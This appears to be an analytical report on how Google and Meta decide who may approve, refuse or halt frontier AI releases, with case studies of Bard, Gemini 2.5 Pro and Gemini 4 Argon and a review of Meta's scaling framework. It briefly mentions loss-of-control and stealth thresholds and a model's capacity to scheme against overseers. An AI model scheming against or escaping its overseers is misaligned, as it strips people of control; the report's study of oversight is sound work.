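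In the fifth step, someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, the decision can depend on how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may count the added risk of its own release as low. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead, but it also means that a careless launch elsewhere can make a Gemini model easier to approve without anyone making Gemini safer. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective and describes its aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

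### What has to wait for approval

The decision in the fifth step covers only some of what Google might do with a model, depending on which kind of threshold the model has reached.

| What the model has reached | External release | High-risk internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCL or TCL | Acceptable without further review | Acceptable without further review | Acceptable without further review |
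| A misuse level (CBRN, cyber or manipulation) | Waits for approval | No approval needed | No approval needed, but a security condition applies |
| An ML R&D or stealth level | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | No approval needed, but a security condition applies |

High-risk internal use means giving Google employees a model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" internal use instead. The new definition seems better because a dozen researchers with a model that runs their experiments may create more risk than 50,000 employees who use it to write emails.

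Google does not hold back internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse level, because it believes that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of an employee misusing it. So our biology model could be used inside Google while its public release waited.

Further development never needs the governance function's approval. This is reasonable for most misuse risks, because a model with no users can't help anyone build a weapon, and engineers may need to train it further to make it safe. It is less reassuring for misalignment, where the danger comes partly from the model itself.

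The security condition is the only part of version 3.1 that could still stop development. Google recommends a level of security for each CCL, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For a model that could automate a whole research team, it recommends level 4, which includes isolated weights and hardened data centres. Read literally, the framework makes further development unacceptable if Google's security falls short of the recommended level. However, Google can also meet the condition by judging its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The framework assigns that judgement to "we", not to the governance function, and does not specify what happens if Google judges its security inadequate.

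Version 3.1 ties a full capability assessment to a model's first external release but sets no deadline for one before the model's first high-risk use inside Google. A model kept inside the company for months could therefore start automating research before anyone had formally determined that it needed approval to do so. Google probably tests earlier, since it says it runs the process on various checkpoints during development "as appropriate", but outsiders can't tell when.

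The definition of one CCL delays approval. Version 2.0 covered models that could be used, or had been used, to speed up AI development substantially. Since version 3.0, a model reaches this CCL only if it "has been used" to do so. Read literally, this definition requires approval for high-risk work only after Google's staff have already used the model for it. Alert thresholds should give some earlier warning, but they trigger a response plan, which no specific person or body has had to approve since version 3.0.

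### Councils that advise and a forum that approves

Google has described several bodies that might be the governance function, and the verbs it uses for them differ.

The Responsibility and Safety Council has met since about 2018. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government, described it as a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders. A separate team first worked with a model's developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment of the model's risks, benefits and safeguards. The council then used this assessment and test results to recommend whether further development or deployment should proceed, and under what conditions, so it could recommend stopping development but could not order it.

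Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page, as of March 2026, listed the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. According to the page, the council "evaluates" projects against Google's AI Principles and spends its time "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. Google DeepMind (2025) also described it in December as monitoring emerging risks and reviewing ethics and safety assessments. None of these descriptions includes a power to refuse.

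Shane Legg, the lab's chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says the council analyses risks and makes "recommendations on safety measures". Legg co-wrote the post, so the wording is probably deliberate. But under version 2.0 of the framework, published two months earlier, the council could approve response plans. Both descriptions could be accurate if the council advised on most matters and held a binding vote only on those plans. If so, it may have lost that vote when version 3.0 replaced version 2.0, or may have kept it under internal rules that Google hasn't published.

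The Trust & Compliance Council is the least documented of the three. Version 2.0 mentions it but doesn't describe its leader, members or powers. It was the only one that belonged to Google rather than the lab, so it might have been able to refuse something the lab's leaders wanted. In 2023 Google also had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives for novel and high-risk questions about models. One council may have replaced the other, but no public record connects them.

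The clearest statement about approval comes from outside the framework, in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an account of its responsible-AI work published in February. The report describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through other reviews, so a Gemini model would go through at least two before it was used in Search. The report also mentions an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, but the council only makes recommendations.

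The forum has launch authority if a release cannot go ahead without its approval. Google has not published who sits on the forum, who chairs it, whether one member can block a release or whether anyone can appeal. The forum that "approves" a release could be a panel of safety specialists or a weekly meeting of the executives responsible for shipping Gemini.

A more senior person may also run the whole system. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (February 2025) identified Tom Lue as the lab's general counsel and head of governance. His title makes him an obvious candidate for a role in the "governance function", but it doesn't show whether he makes the decisions.

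### The risk assessors leave the lab

All published descriptions of the councils predate the August 2026 change of command, and no later list of members has been found. Ibrahim, King and Legg may still lead the councils, but even then their positions may have changed because Hassabis no longer runs the lab.

A second reorganisation followed within weeks. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, which handles public policy and lobbying. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes them as the specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. If so, they probably produce much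 of the evidence that the framework's approver relies on. King's title suggests she may have led the team, in which case one co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council would now work outside the lab.

DIGITIMES reported that some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. A department that lobbies governments has its own reasons to dislike alarming test results, especially while lawmakers are debating how to regulate AI. The assessors may also lose some of their access to unfinished models.

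But the move could also help, because the assessors no longer work under Kavukcuoglu, who has to deliver Gemini. If they and the lab disagreed about a release, their first shared boss would probably be Pichai, so he might hear of disputes that Kavukcuoglu could previously have settled alone. This benefit depends on two things that aren't known: whether the head of global affairs would take a dispute to Pichai, and whether the Launch Review forum would have to wait while this happened.

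### The chain link by link

Combining the framework with the other documents gives the following chain.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators test a new frontier model before its first external release | Version 3.1 requires it | Documented |
| A governance function must accept the remaining risk before the release of a model that has reached a threshold | Version 3.1 requires it | Documented |
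| For releases, that function is the Launch Review forum | Google reports that the forum approves model releases but does not connect it with the framework | Inferred |
| An identifiable body approves high-risk internal use | Version 3.1 requires approval but identifies no body | Unknown |
| The two lab councils advise on the decision | Company descriptions up to March 2026 | Documented until then, unknown since |
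| Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can overrule a refusal | The forum belongs to the lab that Kavukcuoglu leads under Pichai, and no published rule protects its decisions | Inferred |
| Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can halt development | One oversees Gemini's development and the other is his boss | Inferred |
| Anyone else can halt development | Version 2.0 let a response plan include a hold, and later versions do not | Unknown |

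Google has a documented commitment to internal approval before it releases a model that has reached a threshold. The Launch Review forum probably gives this approval. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because it would be odd for Google to have a forum that approves model releases and then send the riskiest ones somewhere else. Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could probably overrule a refusal as a matter of ordinary management, but this inference is weaker, because Google may have an internal rule that makes overruling difficult.

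The chain of authority is weaker for halting development than for approving a model. Both executives can presumably stop a training run, as they can any other project. It would matter more for safety if another person or body could order a stop when those two would rather continue, or if a rule obliged them to stop. Version 1.0 came close to such a rule, and version 2.0 allowed for a decision to stop. In version 3.1, only the security condition does either, and Google itself judges whether it has met that condition.

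### Why Google might leave the approver unnamed

Staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, write the Frontier Risk newsletter in a personal capacity. Their article on version 3.1 describes it as an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security standard for misuse risks. The author is much less impressed with the governance section and wants to know who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

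The criticism is right about the framework, but Google had published a partial answer two months earlier, when it described the Launch Review forum in its progress report. Readers can combine the two documents to make a reasonable guess about who blocks a release. The questions about escalation and disagreement have no public answer, and without one, readers can't tell whether a decision to block a release would stand.

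Google has not explained why it removed the council names or the wording about a hold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, gives reasons for adding a manipulation CCL and for reviewing some internal uses. It attributes the update as a whole to outside collaboration, lessons from earlier versions and evolving practice in the field. King co-chaired one of the councils whose names were removed, but the post does not mention the change. The note that Google added to the post in April 2026 for version 3.1 covers the TCLs and the more detailed risk process.

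Google may have innocent reasons for using a general phrase. Such a phrase stays accurate when a company renames or merges its committees, and Google reorganises often. Different bodies may also be responsible for different types of model.

Regulation is another likely influence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, calls for companies to define responsibilities for severe risks at all levels of the organisation, and Google's one paragraph on governance uses nearly the same words. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a specific promise can become a legal liability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet such obligations, while Google kept a single text. Lawyers reviewing that text would have had good reason to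 prefer "the appropriate governance function" to a named council, and to delete a sentence about halting development. This explanation is inferred from the timing and the wording, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that Google abolished its reviews, which it continued to describe elsewhere.

If regulation did shape the wording, officials may know more than the public, because companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office under the European code. Google DeepMind also aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This aim is weaker than a duty, and the company itself judges whether a risk meets that description. It makes no similar commitment to tell the public who approved a model or whether anyone objected.

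The main check on the framework is also internal. Google reviews the text, and how well its staff have followed it, at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" then look at the results. Google involves outside experts when it considers this appropriate. An independent auditor could learn a good deal without judging any biology or computer science by asking, for each release, who approved it and when, which test results they had read, and whether anyone had voted against it. Google's staff could answer these questions in an afternoon if responsibilities are as clearly defined as Google claims in version 3.1.

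## Three Google launches and what they show about refusal

Most of what outsiders learn about who has authority over Google's launches comes from leaks and complaints. Three launches between 2023 and 2026 left enough evidence to ask who could have refused to launch, who accepted the risk, what created pressure to move quickly, and what Google published.

### Bard, March 2023

Bard was Google's competitor to ChatGPT and the forerunner of the Gemini app. Google opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, and called it an early experiment. The Frontier Safety Framework did not exist yet. A Responsible Innovation group under Jen Gennai reviewed new AI products, and an executive committee called the Advanced Technology Review Council handled sensitive ones.

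In April, Grant and Weise reported in the New York Times (*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, 2023) that two of Gennai's reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's launch because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms to the document.

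In a Bloomberg investigation later that month, Gennai told Alba and Love that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had sent the analysis up to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who had judged a limited experimental launch appropriate, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

The two accounts differ on whether Gennai's changes made Bard look safer than her reviewers thought it was. They agree that the reviewers could only advise and that people above them decided. The senior leaders therefore had launch authority, and the grade for that link is "reported".

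In STPA's terms, the senior leaders were the controller and the risk assessment was their feedback. If they saw only the edited version, they may have approved Bard in good faith without knowing that two reviewers had wanted to block it. Nobody has reported whether they found out some other way. Google could easily have avoided this problem by requiring that whoever made the decision receive the reviewers' own text, with Gennai's disagreements attached.

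The pressure for speed came from Google's leadership. At a meeting after ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer, told the executives on the review council that AI was the company's priority and that Pichai was pushing hard to release it. This account comes from a recording, which the Times reviewed, of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff. She said some of the executives told the meeting they would maintain safety standards.

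Walker also ran global affairs, which included Gennai's group, according to a January 2024 Wired report on Google's decision to split the group up. So Bard's reviewers worked under the executive who had passed on the instruction to hurry. This is a discouraging precedent, and the closest one, for Google's reported plan to move Gemini's risk assessors into global affairs in 2026.

At launch, Google published an overview of Bard in which it admitted that the chatbot could give false or biased answers, but it did not publish the risk assessment. The company later told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of internal debates. If that is true, the reviewers changed the launch even though they couldn't refuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a count of stops would miss this kind of effect.

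### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without publishing a model card, a short document describing how a developer built and tested a model. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) found that Google still hadn't published it. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on the abilities and limits of its significant new models. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and also committed to being open about its risk assessments.

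The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations", its term for tests that staff outside the model's team run to inform release decisions. Nobody had shown that Google skipped the tests, so the dispute was about disclosure. Without a model card, outsiders couldn't check what the tests had found or whether the results supported a launch.

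Google published a six-page model card in mid-April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it meagre. Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments. It said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the base model.

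In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME reported on it. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to disclose which outside bodies tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

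The parliamentarians were right in the ordinary sense of "deployed", because members of the public were using the model in March. Google's defence is stronger under the literal wording of the Seoul commitments, which include transparency but no deadline, so a company that publishes three weeks late can still say that it has published.

No public document identifies who accepted the model's risks. Hassabis ran both the lab and the Gemini app at the time, so he could presumably have refused the release, but this is an inference from the organisation chart. OpenAI was more specific in the system card it published the same month for its o3 and o4-mini models. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the company's "High" risk threshold, but it did not say who approved the launch.

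### How the word "experimental" moves a deadline

In early 2025, Google told developers that its experimental models were not for production use, meaning customers shouldn't build finished products on them, and that it might replace one with another without notice. On the same page, it said the models were available to all users and gave three reasons for releasing them, two of them about speed: to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly, and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google".

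For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the amount of safety information grew as the label changed.

| Date in 2025 | Status of the model | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | No model card |
| Mid-April | Preview | Six-page model card |
| 17 June | Stable, for general use | Full technical report due |

The final step, the release of the stable version, came on 17 June by Google's account, 12 weeks after the first. Google had tied the technical report to general availability, the point at which it offers a finished product to all customers. It also used its labels loosely. In a footnote to its May update of the card, Google renamed the version it had been calling "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)", although the model was the same.

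A model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which links to cards going back to Gemini 1.0, does not list one for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

These labels address reliability better than safety. A developer who knows that a model may disappear next week can plan for it, but labelling a model unfinished doesn't deter someone who wants help with a cyber attack or protect the victims.

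The label could also have delayed an approval. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, then in force, required approval of the safety case only before general release, so Google could have left a model that had reached a CCL open to the public as an experiment for months before anyone had to approve the safety case. As far as anyone knows, this didn't happen with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of published information about AI agents, Google concluded that the model did not reach the CCLs for autonomy, uplift or instrumental reasoning, which covers a model's ability to scheme against its overseers.

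Google closed this gap in September 2025, when version 3.0 extended approval to all external releases. California's SB 53 addressed part of the disclosure problem by requiring developers, since January 2026, to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to fit an "experiment" into that exception, but that would be hard to defend for a model with millions of users.

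Gennai had also called Bard an experiment two years earlier. In her account, that label took the decision on whether to proceed away from the reviewers. Whoever chooses the label can therefore influence who gets a say and when, and Google has not published who chooses it.

### Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026

Google announced its new flagship model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Outside Google, only members of the Fairwind Program, a scheme for vetted cyber defenders, could use it at first. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that the programme had signed up more than 650 organisations since 3 September. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against people using Argon for cyber attacks or weapons development.

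Fairwind members and Google's own teams received a version without the cyber guardrails. This makes sense because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and a model that refuses to discuss those flaws is of little use. But it meant Google's main protection in this first stage was its choice of users.

Google had given no date for a general launch, Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The launch came 13 days later, on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Developers and businesses could buy access at an introductory price that would double after 30 November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Consumers needed a paid subscription to use Argon in the Gemini app or in Search's AI Mode, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini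 4 Argon is finally here*.

#### What the safety report covers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, is more than 90 pages long, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was six. The report assesses CCLs separately for CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on independent external testing for the first three. Its listed safeguards include training, interventions while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts, and restricted access through Fairwind.

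The section headings do not show which CCLs Google could not rule out. Cybersecurity is the most likely, judging by an earlier model and by how Google released this one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold in February, though not the CCL, according to the card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The Argon report's section on misuse safeguards covers tests for cybersecurity and CBRN, so Google was evidently relying on safeguards in both.

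That still doesn't show that Argon reached a CCL in either area. Google doesn't wait for a model to reach a CCL before adding safeguards. It wrote in the 3.1 Pro card that it was continuing to deploy cyber mitigations for a model below that level.

The headings about AI research are more informative. They include the findings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The first finding suggests that Argon had not reached the CCL for models that have already sped up AI development substantially.

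Google's staff had also had time to find out, since thousands of them were already using Argon by 30 September. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products at the lab, told Mills that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems (*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026).

#### Who accepted the risk

No heading in the report's chapters on mitigations, misuse and loss of control mentions an approver or a release decision. Kavukcuoglu's name is on both announcements, but that doesn't establish who made the decision. The lab's Launch Review forum is still the best candidate, and that finding is still graded "inferred".

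If Argon had reached a threshold that requires approval, Google needed that approval by 30 September, because giving 650 outside organisations access is an external release by any ordinary reading. The framework allows the decision to depend on how widely Google plans to release a model. Somebody may therefore have accepted the risk for vetted defenders first and for everyone else two weeks later, or may have approved both stages at once with conditions for moving to the second. Outsiders can't tell which from the release dates, because the dates would be the same either way.

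The US government could perhaps have refused too. Google gave officials early access to Argon under a voluntary process for vetting powerful models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in June, before that process existed, the government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. So Google's executives had good reason to think that an objection raised in the voluntary process might become an order.

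The commercial pressure was at least as strong. Argon arrived nearly a year after Gemini 3, Google's previous flagship generation, and Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model expected in between, never came out. Mills described a successful launch as a chance for a massive catch-up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu had been in charge for eight weeks, with a mandate to move faster, when he announced that the model would go to a restricted group first. The decision is some evidence of restraint, because a leader who cared only about speed would probably have sold Argon to everyone that day, but a 13-day wait also gave up fairly little.

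### Why a delay does not prove a refusal

The two weeks between Argon's launches could have passed without anyone at Google refusing a release. A reviewer may have refused the wide release until the safeguards improved, but Google may equally have planned both stages from the start, waited for the government's testers, or wanted a small group of expert users to find faults. On the day of the first launch, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model's performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. If the employees were right, Google also had a commercial reason to gather feedback first.

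A staged launch is weak evidence that a reviewer refused an immediate wide release, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that, before the launch, an analyst thought there was a 20% chance of a refusal. If a reviewer did refuse, Google would almost certainly stage the launch, say 90% of the time. But even without a refusal, Google would perhaps stage it 60% of the time, because Anthropic had already restricted its most advanced model and the government had set up its vetting process. Seeing a staged launch should then raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 27%. The gap between 90% and 60% matters more than the exact figures, and as more companies stage their launches routinely, the gap shrinks and staging becomes weaker evidence of a refusal.

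Better evidence would show a conflict, such as a reviewer objecting after a particular test and the launch then moving from an internally scheduled date that a product manager wanted to keep. No one has reported any of this for Argon. Google also never announced a date for the wide launch, so a refusal could not have changed a public deadline.

Even proof that someone refused the wide release would show only that they could block a launch. Google's teams kept using the version of Argon without cyber guardrails while the public waited. Neither Google nor any news report has described a pause in the model's training or internal use.

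The public record probably overstates how often reviewers fail to stop a launch. Bard's reviewers became news because Google launched the product despite their objections and people familiar with the process talked to reporters. When executives accept a reviewer's refusal, the reviewer has little reason to go to the press, and the company has little reason to announce that it built something unsafe. The lack of reported successes therefore doesn't show that reviewers never succeed.

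### Releases that Google did stop

A few successful refusals became public. Around 2020 two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built a chatbot called Meena and pressed the company to let outsiders use it. Kruppa and Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal (*How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening*, 2023) that executives refused several times, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021 to found their own company.

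*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, a 2022 paper by Saharia, Chan and colleagues at Google, describes Imagen, a system that makes pictures from text. The researchers wrote that "we" had decided not to release the code or a public demonstration because of the risk of misuse. This documents the refusal, but "we" could mean the researchers or managers above them.

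In February 2024, Google also withdrew a feature about three weeks after launching it. It stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because the model had produced historically absurd images, including racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, whose group ran the app at the time, explained the decision in a public post. The problem was inaccuracy and offence more than severe harm, and users had found it before Google acted. Still, the withdrawal shows that the company can switch off part of a popular product within days.

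Meena is the most informative of these cases because it was a chatbot like Bard. Google's executives could refuse to launch a chatbot in 2020 and presumably still could in 2023, but by then ChatGPT had been released, so refusing meant leaving the market to a rival. When the executives' priorities changed, Gennai's reviewers had no authority of their own to refuse a launch.

All of these stops predate the Frontier Safety Framework. There is no publicly known case of Google using the framework to refuse a Gemini release or stop a model's development.

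## Who may stop a model under Meta's written frameworks

Meta has published two frameworks for catastrophic risks from its AI models. It published the first, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025. Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, on 7 April 2026, a day before launching Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Unlike Google's framework, version 2 gives the job titles of the people who decide. Meta also dropped a promise to stop developing the most dangerous models.

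Under both frameworks, Meta's staff pick a catastrophic outcome they must prevent, such as unskilled people obtaining biological weapons, and write threat scenarios for how it could happen. They then test how much a model would help cause it. The 2025 framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

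### The stop that Meta promised in 2025

Under the first framework, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model if it was "critical", meaning that it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk for the planned release. An archived copy of the framework is numbered 1.1, but Meta's later change log lists only one initial version, with the same date, so versions 1.0 and 1.1 probably differed little.

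To stop a model, staff would have paused development, reduced the risk as far as they could, and looked for other obstacles that still prevented the catastrophe. For example, a model might guide someone through making a pathogen, but the person might have no way to spread it. If staff had found such an obstacle, they would have added new scenarios to the framework, tested the model again and assigned it to the risk level that then fitted. If they had found none, the model would have stayed on hold until they identified adequate safeguards. Development could therefore have resumed without any new safeguard if Meta concluded that attackers would fail for some other reason.

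The framework included a commitment to halt but did not identify who would order it. "A leadership team" approved releases, and "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final judgement of how much a model would help an attacker. Meta did not list the members of either group.

### What "Develop with Mitigations" changes

The change log at the end of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* records that the measure at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

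| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk level | Unnamed senior decision-makers | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | One or both of those officers, depending on the passage |
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
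| Measure at critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| When development may go on | Staff have identified adequate safeguards, or found other obstacles to the catastrophe | Staff have validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Measure at high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |

Some of the conditions behind the new label are stricter, although the label itself sounds much weaker. More models should now count as critical, because a model can reach that level while Meta is still building it. This might happen if thieves could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, or if the model itself could act dangerously inside the company. To resume development, staff must now put a safeguard in place and show that it works, rather than just identify one. Meta can also no longer reclassify a model after finding other obstacles.

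In one passage of version 2, Meta concedes that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need wide access to the model. If Meta followed that passage, it would stop work on the model until the safeguards were ready, whatever it called the halt.

The table of risk levels in version 2 contains a looser test, which allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta doesn't define "acceptable". A manager could therefore cite the table to justify continuing training, or the stricter passage two pages later to justify stopping. It was easier to hold Meta to the 2025 text, because an outsider who learned that training had continued on a critical model would have known that Meta had broken its commitment.

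The change at the high risk level matters less. In 2025, "Do not release" already came with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release the model. The replacement, "Deploy with mitigations", describes the same process but names its final step. Neither framework requires Meta to pause development at this level.

### Which officer acts at each stage

Version 2 has three stages, called anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. Suppose Meta is planning a new model that it expects to be good at biology.

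In the first stage, staff predict what the model will be able to do and compare it with similar models from Meta and its rivals. They also hold workshops, sometimes with outside experts, to look for new threats. No particular officer has a task at this stage.

In the second stage, staff usually test a version of the model without safeguards to see the full danger. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then assign a risk level based on the results. A model is high-risk if its deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and moderate or lower if it has relevant abilities but couldn't contribute that much. If our biology model is rated high-risk, staff add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and test whether attackers can get around them.

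In the third stage, research or product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from other fields if needed. An officer then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves deployment. Outright refusal isn't on this list, although an officer could block deployment by requiring safeguards that nobody knows how to build.

| Decision | Who makes it under version 2 |
|---|---|
| Assigning the risk level | The chief AI officer and the director |
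| Overseeing access to a critical model's weights | The chief AI officer "and/or" the director |
| Approving deployment | The chief AI officer or the director (section 2.1.3); the chief AI officer (section 2.3) |
| Letting development of a critical model continue | No officer named |
| Confirming changes to the framework | The director and the chief AI officer |

The two officers can trigger the rule by rating a model critical, but the third stage covers only deployment, and Meta does not specify who then decides whether development may continue. The chief AI officer would most likely decide, since that officer oversees the whole process of evaluation and mitigation.

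Version 2 contains one hold that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Evaluators give each model a set of simple hacking challenges and measure the share it solves at least once in ten attempts. If that share reaches 75% in any category of challenge, the model is provisionally high-risk, and Meta will not go ahead with that deployment until harder tests are complete. A rule like this is useful because an executive who wants to launch can't just interpret the evidence optimistically and would have to break the rule in view of at least the evaluators.

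Other people at Meta may be able to block a launch. The company requires a risk review for every new launch. It also has a "centralized review process" that involves "senior decision-makers", a phrase carried over from the 2025 framework. Meta doesn't explain how either process relates to the two officers' decisions.

### When the two officers disagree

Section 2.1.3 lets either officer approve deployment, but section 2.3 requires the chief AI officer's approval, a difference that matters only if the two officers disagree.

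| Chief AI officer | Director | Section 2.1.3 alone | With section 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Meta deploys | Meta deploys |
| Approves | Wants more safeguards | Two conflicting decisions | Nothing in the text prevents deployment |
| Wants more safeguards | Approves | Two conflicting decisions | Meta does not deploy |
| Wants more safeguards | Wants more safeguards | Meta does not deploy | Meta does not deploy |

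With section 2.3 included, the result follows the chief AI officer's view in every row. The simplest way to reconcile the two passages is that the director can approve routine cases or send a model back for more work, but only until the chief AI officer steps in. On that reading, the director runs the process and advises the chief AI officer, who holds launch authority.

The director has a better chance of stopping a launch earlier, when the risk level is set. The text for that step names the director "and" the chief AI officer, and Meta cannot consider a model for deployment until it has taken the measures that the assigned level requires. If the director insisted that a model was high-risk while the chief AI officer called it moderate, then on a literal reading the model would have no assigned level and the launch would have to wait. The director probably couldn't keep up the refusal for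 long, because the chief AI officer is also the director's supervisor. Version 2 provides no appeal to anyone more senior, and it does not protect a director who refuses to sign from being removed.

Leveson and Thomas would have someone more senior settle a dispute like this. If Meta's chief AI officer also manages the project, one party to the dispute settles it.

### Money, complaints and security

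The chief AI officer must make sure the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This commitment matters because tests on large models need a lot of computing power. But the chief AI officer also decides whether it has been met. If short of chips for a training run, the officer could take some from the evaluators and judge that they still had enough.

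Complaints take a similar route. Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith. All reports ultimately go to the chief AI officer, the director and Meta's internal governance function, which checks compliance. So if an engineer believed that the chief AI officer had approved an unsafe model, the complaint would go to him, among others. The governance function is the main safeguard against his suppressing it, but its usefulness depends on whom it reports to, which Meta does not specify. In April 2026 the company was still developing parts of this procedure.

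Meta will tighten access to the weights of a model at the critical level insofar as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The commercial condition appears in both the 2025 framework and version 2. Oddly, neither text mentions commercial practicability at the high level, where a stolen model would do less damage.

"Commercially practicable" lets Meta forgo protection that it could provide but finds too expensive, and the officers who oversee the controls would presumably judge what is too expensive. Meta may only be avoiding a promise it can't keep, since perfect protection against a determined government may be impossible at any price, but the word "feasible" already covers that problem. If security fell short because of expense, the sensible response would be to stop building the model, but Meta removed its promise to do so.

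### Who holds the two posts

Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. He still held the post on 23 November 2026, when The New Indian Express published *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, which covers his call for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI.

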